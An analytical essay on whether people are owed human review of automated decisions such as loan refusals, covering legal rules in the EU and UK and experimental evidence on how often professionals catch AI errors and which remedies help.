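Refused applicants may want to know why the bank refused them, so that they can accept the decision or fight it. A loan officer can tell them only if she knows. As Crootof and colleagues point out, an officer who does not understand the basis of a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation after the fact. Rubber-stamping therefore defeats reason-giving as well as error correction. If the officer confirms a refusal without reading it and types "insufficient income" underneath, the applicant may end up disputing the wrong point. In a study by Martin and Waldman that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them, so an officer's signature could help a bank win acceptance for a refusal even when the reasons she gives are worthless.

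The argument from dignity has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, the officer protects the applicant's dignity by doing something for her, such as considering her circumstances or hearing her objection, so an officer who does nothing of the kind doesn't protect it. The stronger version holds that a human decision is more respectful in itself, because a machine reduces the applicant to a "data shadow". But an officer who sees only a score and clicks a button is also judging the data shadow, so unthinking approval seems to fail to respect the applicant on this version too.

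Automation bias can affect even an officer who reads the whole file, telephones the applicant and thinks hard. She may still give the score too much weight and make the same mistake as a colleague who never opened the file. But she has met the applicant as a person, and *Proceduralizing control and discretion* describes such an encounter as essential to feeling heard. The value of that hearing depends on whether anything the applicant said could have changed the officer's mind.

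Carelessness does much less to undermine responsibility. A named official can answer for a decision she barely looked at, and if she had the time and information to judge it properly, her carelessness makes her more to blame. If she lacked that time and information, she is only what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. On the ship's new navigation system, the notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. At the bank, a head of lending could also bear responsibility without reviewing any files, which would give the applicant someone to hold to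 account but would not mean that anyone had judged her case.

Slowing a process demands even less of the reviewer. If regulators required a person to approve every trade on a stock exchange, trading would slow to human speed even if she approved each trade without reading it. A compulsory delay would have the same effect without a reviewer.

The purposes of human review that a careless reviewer undermines least are the ones that don't require her judgement. Anyone who thinks the bank owes applicants human judgement must therefore rely on reasons and dignity, or on the idea that each case deserves to be decided on its own merits.

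### Deciding a case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this idea individual justice, which means assessing each case without comparing it to earlier ones or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital. The bank's system has learned from past customers that people who miss three payments often default. The developer could add hospital stays to the data, but the system would then compare her with past customers who had missed payments and been in hospital. An officer can consider what the missed payments show about this applicant.

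Researchers in machine learning use a similar phrase, "individual fairness", for the rule that similar people should get similar results. Binns (2019) argued in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual justice contradicts this rule, because the rule requires comparing people, which individual justice forbids.

Automation bias damages individual justice even when the system is right, because an officer who starts from the score and looks for reasons to agree with it is relying on the generalisation behind it. Counting only her errors would not reveal this.

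Binns sees two difficulties with his own position. Institutions must reconcile individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, and an officer who is free to treat a case as special may do so more readily for people she likes. Institutions may also ration human judgement unfairly. If the bank reserves its officers for wealthy clients and uses the machine for everyone else, it creates a new inequality.

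Another argument appeals to equality between judges and the people they judge. In an article discussed in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that judgement in a democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that anyone who dispenses justice must also be someone to whom the law could apply. A human judge could one day stand trial herself, but a machine could not. They set aside the argument that people decide better, because it may fail as AI improves. Their reasoning applies better to a criminal court than to a bank, which is not dispensing justice when it refuses a loan.

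### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the main justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. He focuses on state decisions, such as those about welfare and bail. He expects machines to make fewer errors than people at the tasks that suit machines, so he thinks accuracy cannot justify the right. He also doubts the argument from dignity, because dealing with an official can be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a stranger who ranks her within minutes and perhaps dislikes her. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, find it easier to talk to because they do not feel judged.

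The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that lawmakers cannot give a right to that kind of attention only to people like her. People whom the system correctly refused, whom he calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will appeal too, and a reviewer cannot easily tell their stories from true ones. Those with money or education may appeal most. If an undeserving claimant wins, a needier one may go without.

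He cites American sentencing as a warning. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

Huq also questions the complaint that machines treat people as members of a group. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue and is probably right. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if the screen had been red. Huq accepts that this difference matters when a court punishes someone for a past act, because a punishment based on statistics does not depend on what the person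 did and so cannot deter anyone. But states mostly use machine learning to predict what people will do, and he sees no obvious objection to using statistics for this.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the system would have sound training data and meet the industry's usual standards. Inspectors would examine the system as a whole, so correcting the fault that harmed Taylor would help everyone it affected. In 2020 Huq saw no strong evidence that people defer too much to machine-learning systems. Such evidence would strengthen his case in one respect, because a reviewer who defers to the machine is unlikely to help someone like Taylor.

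### Replies to Huq

Some of these arguments would count equally against appeals from human decisions. People also appeal when an official was right to refuse them, and the well-off find it easier to appeal, but few would abolish appeals for those reasons. Reviewers can ask for proof, which a liar would struggle to produce. The loan applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payments can show her own statements. Huq is right that the law tolerates some errors, since criminal courts convict some innocent people. But those people can appeal, and no court would turn them away on the grounds that its convictions are accurate on average.

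Institutions can also hear complaints while repairing the system. Huq concedes that individual reviews might help diagnose faults. For example, a series of appeals from one employer's staff could be the first sign that the bank's system misreads their payslips.

Huq's point about humiliation is a good reason to let people choose whether to use their right to human review, since some claimants would rather not face an official. He adds that nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is discretionary. A defendant could agree and still claim a right to a judge who can show it.

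Huq argues that machine decisions do have human reasons behind them, because developers chose the goals and the data. But a developer who has never heard of an applicant cannot have judged whether those general reasons fit her. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are sceptical of what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which infers from the failings of human decision-makers that machines are superior. They object that algorithms change the nature of decisions about people.

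None of these replies removes the harm human review can do. An official who spends an hour on a hopeless appeal has an hour less for someone else. If human review raised the number of wrongful refusals from five in 100 to 20, the 15 extra people refused would have a serious complaint of their own. A right to contest a decision is therefore easier to defend than compulsory review of every decision, because it directs reviewers' time to people who object, who can supply facts that the system lacked.

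The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what courts do. AI company leaders argued over a related boundary in November 2026, after Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Deciding a benefits claim is hard to classify this way, because the agency is doing a routine task but is also exercising government power over the claimant.

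### The European right

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of that later review.

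The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the article broadly in the SCHUFA case, officially *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They were also concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA could withhold that information, and the lender would not have it.

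Because the court looked at how the lender used the score, automation bias can matter in law. If it leads a loan officer to follow nearly every score, the score may count as the decision. How often she agrees with the score is an imperfect sign of this bias, however, because an officer who studied every file would also usually agree with an accurate score.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

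### The British version

The UK has since loosened its rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank may now let a system refuse most loans by itself if the bank informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions, such as explicit consent, apply when the decision uses sensitive data like health or ethnicity.

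Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament set a much lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An intelligence officer who approves everything unread would seem to meet that standard, but a loan officer who did the same would not meet the one in Article 22A.

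The ICO, the data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* summarises the draft as requiring a reviewer who can change the decision before it takes effect, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes account of the relevant data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that designing the system does not count as review, because designers finish their work before anyone makes a real decision. This is a legal counterpart to the reply that developers never judged the applicant.

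A well-trained officer who considers every file could meet these criteria and still rely too heavily on the score. An applicant she misjudged would not have the safeguards in Article 22C, such as the right to contest the decision, because Parliament limited them to solely automated decisions. If she had rubber-stamped the refusal instead, the applicant could demand that someone look at it again.

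The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations already apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. In mid-November 2026, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". Article 22D also lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to write research on automation bias into the rules, or to protect a process in which reviewers approve nearly everything.

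### What evidence of bias would change

If applicants have a claim to human judgement and officers rubber-stamp refusals, the bank has not yet met that claim. When a judge sleeps through a trial, an appeal court may order a new trial, but it does not conclude that the defendant needed no trial. Likewise, evidence of automation bias would not release the bank from its duty to provide human review. The bank would have to change how it reviews refusals, perhaps by sending contested ones to an officer who has not seen the score.

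A right to object can also mean little in practice. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires through mailboxes they often did not check, and when they failed to reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Someone who believes people are owed human judgement would keep the reviewers despite this error rate, but would ask how long they had spent on each case and whether they had spoken to the people they were accusing.

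## How often overseers miss AI errors

The Michigan figures leave out any accusations that human reviewers stopped. Experiments can count both the errors that people catch and those they miss, because the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong. Results from recent experiments with working professionals vary widely. In one, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only a fifth of the mammograms for which they had seen a wrong suggestion. In another, clinicians correctly diagnosed two thirds of the knee scans that an AI system had got wrong.

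### Lenders and recruiters with a biased adviser

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to the loan officer's job. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They tested 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

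The researchers needed applicants whose true quality they could measure, so they asked 528 members of the public to add up as many short rows of numbers as possible in five minutes. The same people also decided how much of an imaginary loan to repay, with real money at stake. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. They saw each person's gender, age, nationality, education and income, and a score for motivation and self-confidence. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

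About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from an AI system that used gender and nationality and tended to favour men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a system that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told people which kind of system they had, and warned those with the biased system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the results, took this as a sign that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. But the professionals did not follow either system much. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps above the other's, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected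 by chance. In the peer-reviewed version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers conclude that they found algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The discriminatory advice still did damage. People who used the discriminatory system chose Italians less often, and although the effect on any one decision was small, it went the same way across more than 5,700 choices. The effect on women is less clear. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. According to the report's main text, both systems reduced this preference, but according to its summary and the peer-reviewed version, the discriminatory system turned it into a bias against women.

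The professionals had little idea how the advice affected them. Those who used the discriminatory system rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, and people's estimates of how much they had relied on the AI were unrelated to how often they had followed it.

The experiment has a serious limit as a test of expert oversight, because the professionals were not experts at this task. Without AI, they chose applicants no better than chance. A recruiter has no special knowledge of who adds up quickly, and a banker can't tell from someone's age and income how generous they will be in a game. Lenders who had followed the AI every time would have got back 115 to 120 points per loan instead of about 109, though the researchers had trained the systems on the same applicants, so these figures may overstate the systems' performance. The results show how professionals treat advice they have no good way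 to check, and are weaker evidence about overseers with relevant expertise, such as a loan officer who knows what a payslip should look like.

### Physicians and a failing machine

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians, who learn to recognise abnormal heartbeats, would notice that an AI system was breaking down. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation for each from a system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

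The researchers had set the recommendations themselves. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every recommendation from the system was wrong by then, so they caught 58% of its errors. That is a poor rate for a task with only two possible answers, since guessing would have scored about 50% and reversing every recommendation would have scored 100%. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

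Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This group scored 52% on the last ten recordings, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first, although the researchers had expected it to catch more errors. Individual scores varied so much that a gap of this size on ten recordings could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the expected benefit.

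This group's first judgements stayed about as accurate throughout. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were worse than their first ones, so they had given up correct answers to agree with an AI that was always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses had dropped by the third set of recordings, but their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth.

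Real systems seldom fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a physician can normally examine the patient, not just listen to a recording. The participants also had little information for judging the system, and someone who disagrees with four recommendations out of ten may reasonably conclude that the recordings are difficult. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share the monitoring, since they can track the system's output across many patients.

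### Errors that people would have made anyway

A doctor who misses an AI system's error might have misread the scan without the AI too, because some scans are hard to read. Skitka's team accounted for this by comparing two groups. Researchers can also have the same doctor read the same scan with and without the AI.

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee scans for tears in the anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI help and once without, two weeks apart. The AI alone was right on 91% of the scans. The clinicians were right on 87.2% without its help and 96.4% with it, so they did better together than either did alone. When the AI was right, the clinicians gave a wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time.

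When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis about 67% of the time, so they missed about a third of its errors. Without the AI, they had been right about 77% of the time on the same scans. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points, and they would have misdiagnosed many of the scans they got wrong even without it.

In 132 of the 290 mistakes that the clinicians made with the AI, the clinician had been right alone and then agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers blamed automation bias for these mistakes. But in about 64 other cases, a clinician who had been wrong alone gave the right diagnosis even though the AI was wrong. People who read a difficult scan twice sometimes change their minds whatever the AI's diagnosis, so the AI probably caused fewer than 132 of the mistakes.

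Overseers did much worse in a study of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, giving them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the most experienced group got 46% right and the least experienced 20%.

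| Task | Who checked | AI answers that were wrong | Wrong AI answers that people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 40 clinicians | 9% | 67% |
| Heart sounds (last ten) | 48 physicians and final-year students | 100% | 58% |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 24% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

These catch rates are less comparable than they look. The heart sound task had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation gave the right answer. Mammograms were rated on a scale with several steps, so a radiologist could reject a wrong rating and still choose another wrong one. The mammogram study also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help.

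Other medical studies have the same problem. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports on an experiment in which physicians were right in 85% to 93% of cases when the AI's advice was correct, depending on how the AI explained it, and in 24% to 26% when the advice was wrong. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, describes a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The group given error-free suggestions scored 85%, and the group whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. That drop is far smaller than the one in the mammogram study, perhaps because the physicians didn't have to look at the suggestions.

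### Deferring to machines or to anyone

A person who accepts a machine's bad advice might accept the same advice from a colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference in how participants in their Dutch experiments on selective adherence responded to advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert.

This finding is often contrasted with the medical experiments, but the two address different questions. Someone who misses half of a machine's errors and half of a colleague's doesn't defer more to machines, but she is still a poor safeguard against the machine's errors. Lawmakers who want to know whether review protects applicants need to know what share of the machine's errors reviewers catch. The comparison with human advice is more useful for choosing a remedy, because warnings about automation are unlikely to help reviewers who tend to agree with everyone.

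The experiment on lending and hiring contains a hint of the same selective pattern. The discriminatory system, which favoured men, influenced male professionals more than female ones. But people's stated preferences for one gender or nationality affected their choices about as strongly with AI as without it. The systems seem to have added their own bias without strengthening the professionals' existing biases.

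A large experiment in Greek schools did find that the label mattered, though only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 working teachers took part. In the example it describes, the work is marked five but deserves eight points, and four of the exercise's five parts are ticked, so the teacher can see everything she needs to correct the mark.

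The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a mark was too harsh, the gap between the teacher's revised mark and a fair one was 22% larger if the original mark was labelled as AI-generated. That difference can still be small. If teachers left a colleague's harsh mark half a point too low on average, they would leave the AI's about 0.6 points too low. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, so Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than this result. The harsh marks are more worrying for a bank, though, because they resemble wrongful refusals.

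### Overseers who catch errors, and experts who ignore good advice

Some of the best evidence that people can catch errors comes from ordinary work. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had made the risk tool display wrong scores for some calls reporting possible abuse or neglect. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

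The staff were well placed to check the scores because they had heard what the caller reported, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's records. Because the fault was an accident rather than a planned experiment, other differences between the calls could have played some part, and the staff did not catch every wrong score. But they were handling real families' cases during a normal day's work, which makes the result more relevant to public agencies than laboratory findings.

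Experts can also rely too little on AI. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, gave five cardiologists 200 ultrasound scans of the heart. Half showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI identified all 100 of these. The cardiologists' diagnosis rates did not improve with its help, but they agreed with each other more and did better at referring patients for further tests. Five cardiologists are too few to represent the profession, but the radiologists in Rajpurkar's chest X-ray study also made too little use of the AI. A paper on an experiment with radiologists and novices states its conclusion in its title, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

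The same profession can look gullible in one study and stubborn in another, partly because researchers choose which kind of mistake to measure. If they plant errors in the AI's answers, they mostly learn how often people accept bad advice, whereas if they use an AI that is nearly always right, they mostly learn how often people reject good advice.

### What makes the results differ

Experience only partly protects overseers from AI errors. In the knee study, wrong AI advice misled each specialist on an average of about 1.6 of the 200 scans, each trainee on 3.1 and each of the other orthopaedic doctors on 4.5. But the AI also corrected about 36 mistakes for each non-specialist, compared with four for each specialist. Keeping the AI from inexperienced doctors to protect them from automation bias would therefore have made their diagnoses worse overall. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect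 of experience on how people coped with the failing system, though their sample was small.

Expertise can also change how much people delegate. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent. People usually decided what to do and left Claude to decide how. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. Experts may succeed more often because they catch more of Claude's mistakes, or because they give it clearer instructions. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the study doesn't establish how often people catch Claude's mistakes.

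The overseer's own information may matter more than her experience. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that background information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions on average did not. Allegheny's staff could draw on the phone call, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI systems to facts that the professionals could also see, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial had no patient in front of them. These designs make the comparison cleaner, but they remove a main reason for having a person check the AI, which is that the person may have information the AI lacks, as a loan officer does after telephoning an applicant.

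Overseers can have the information they need to catch an error and still miss it if they don't look at that information. The Greek teachers had the correct arithmetic on the page, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges on the same screen. *Check the box!*, a study of AI used to preselect job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. Reading times in the knee study suggest that an AI can make people check less. The non-specialists spent about 16 seconds on each scan without the AI and nine seconds with it, while the specialists spent between eight and nine seconds either way. Some of the time saved was probably a gain in efficiency, since the non-specialists also became far more accurate.

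Overseers probably miss more errors when their workload is heavy. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay a recording as often as they liked, which few doctors can do in a busy clinic. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness, time pressure and competing tasks to make oversight harder in practice. But none of the experiments with planted errors described here compared a heavy workload with a light one, so a bank cannot use them to work out how many files per day are too many.

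Errors were also much more common in most of these experiments than they would be in a good system, because researchers need enough errors to measure how often people miss them. The knee study produced 8,000 readings with AI, and if the system had been wrong once in 1,000 scans, only about eight of those readings would have involved an error. Since people tend to miss rare failures, the laboratory figures probably understate how often overseers would miss a good system's errors. They may overstate it for errors that make no sense to anyone who knows the case, since experimenters usually plant errors that look plausible.

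Incentives are the least explored of these conditions. Gaudeul and colleagues paid people for choosing well, but payment could not make up for knowledge they lacked. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system. They also complained that nobody had told them whether their decisions turned out well. Without that feedback, an officer cannot learn which of her overrides were mistakes. If her manager questions every override but never a confirmation, agreeing with the system is also safer for her career.

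### Whether people are generally poor at checking AI

People vary in how well they check AI. The lenders and recruiters mostly ignored their AI systems, and the cardiologists failed to benefit from one that found every severe case. The clinicians who read knee scans caught most of their system's errors and were more accurate than it was. Nobody could predict from these results what share of errors a loan officer would catch, since the share ranges from 20% to 67% in medicine alone.

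There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that people miss a large share of a machine's errors when they see the same information as the machine and nobody tells them which answers were right. None of the experiments with planted or naturally occurring errors found professionals who caught nearly all of them. The evidence covers some sectors far better than others. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, notes that the idea of automation bias came from research in aviation and healthcare, and most of the figures above still come from medicine. The one large experiment on lending used players in a game as the "borrowers".

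People's inability to notice an AI's influence on them seems to be more general than any particular rate of catching errors. The professionals in Italy and Germany could not accurately report how much they had relied on their systems. Most of the physicians did not notice that their AI had stopped working. After the knee study, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them, although it had misled clinicians at every level of experience. If a regulator asks overseers whether they still think for themselves, most will therefore sincerely say yes, including people who no longer do.

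For an untested bank, the best guess at how often its officers miss errors depends on how it arranges their work. An officer who has time, meets applicants herself and regularly learns how her past decisions turned out has advantages that most people in these experiments lacked, and the evidence from Allegheny's staff is some reason to trust her. If she sees only the system's file and score, and never learns which refusals were mistaken, she is in much the same position as the physicians with the failing AI.

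## Whether training, interfaces and procedures make overseers reliable

If overseers' performance depends on how a bank arranges their work, the bank may be able to make them reliable by rearranging it. Walter hopes so and therefore wants tests of oversight to include trials of improvements. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training or warnings can keep people alert when they oversee a machine that is usually right, and would rather divide up the task.

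A remedy has to help overseers tell wrong recommendations from right ones, not just catch more errors. Suppose the bank's system gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and a new warning makes the loan officer 10 percentage points more likely to reject any recommendation, right or wrong. She corrects 10 more mistakes but overturns 90 more correct decisions. A study that counts only the errors people catch cannot show whether a remedy helps them tell the difference.

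### Warnings and training

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning like the ones chatbots display. They gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count. Each person answered alone, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

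The reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the bean task. Of two more elaborate designs, one highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest, and the other left out the model's final answer. Their main effect was to make people keep their own answers, and there was some sign that people also ignored more good advice. None of the three designs significantly improved people's final answers. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), calls this the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That slightly understates the reminder's effect, since it did change behaviour on one of the two tasks.

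The physicians who did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician. The course evidently did not make them immune. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of older experiments, as summarised by Tan (2026) in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, similarly concluded that training alone does not prevent automation bias and that experts are subject to it as well as novices.

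The same team then tested an addition to the training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

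This is one of the more encouraging results with a current language model. The score covered all six cases, so physicians who rejected everything would have lost marks on the three where the advice was sound. But half of the advice was wrong, and general suspicion does much less harm there than at a bank whose system is right nine times out of ten. The light's colour also came from the ratings of three other language models, so Qazi and colleagues were partly testing a machine check on the advice. If those three models share the first model's error, the physician sees a green light for wrong advice. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

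### Paying people for accuracy

A bank could instead reward the officer for good results, expecting her to check more carefully if she has something to lose. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had nearly 1,500 people estimate apartment prices, see an algorithm's estimate and revise their own. They measured how far each person moved towards the algorithm's estimate, where 0% means ignoring it and 100% means adopting it. People whose pay depended on their accuracy moved about 14 percentage points further than people on fixed pay in the first task, and about nine points further in later tasks.

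So paying for accuracy made people rely on the algorithm more. That is sensible if its estimates are better than theirs, but a regulator would not expect accountability to have this effect. By contrast, *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong advice when verifying it becomes more worthwhile to them. Both findings would make sense if people who want a good result check the advice when they can, and otherwise rely on whichever source seems more accurate. If so, a bonus would help an officer who can check a score against payslips, but might only make an officer who has just the score defer to it more. Money is also an imperfect substitute for accountability at work, where a manager may ask for reasons as well as results.

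### Explanations that support wrong answers

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues reported, as Tan also summarises, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not these were correct, which lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate. Many designers had hoped that explanations would help overseers notice when a system's reasons were bad. But a wrong answer can come with a plausible reason, and people may take the mere presence of a reason as a sign of competence. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed less accurately when advised by a biased AI, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

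Language models can produce long explanations in ordinary prose, which might make their mistakes easier to spot. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns below cover advice in which the diagnosis and the explanation were both right or both wrong.

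| Advice from GPT-4 | How often its first diagnosis was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists judging the advice better. The table gives that only limited support, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain must have come from the advice itself, since GPT-4 made better diagnoses when told to reason step by step. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the three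 kinds of advice were all right or all wrong.

Radiologists in this trial deferred to mistakes most when they saw the ranked list, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists don't think of a sixth. However, the mistakes were not in the same cases across the three formats, which may explain some of the difference.

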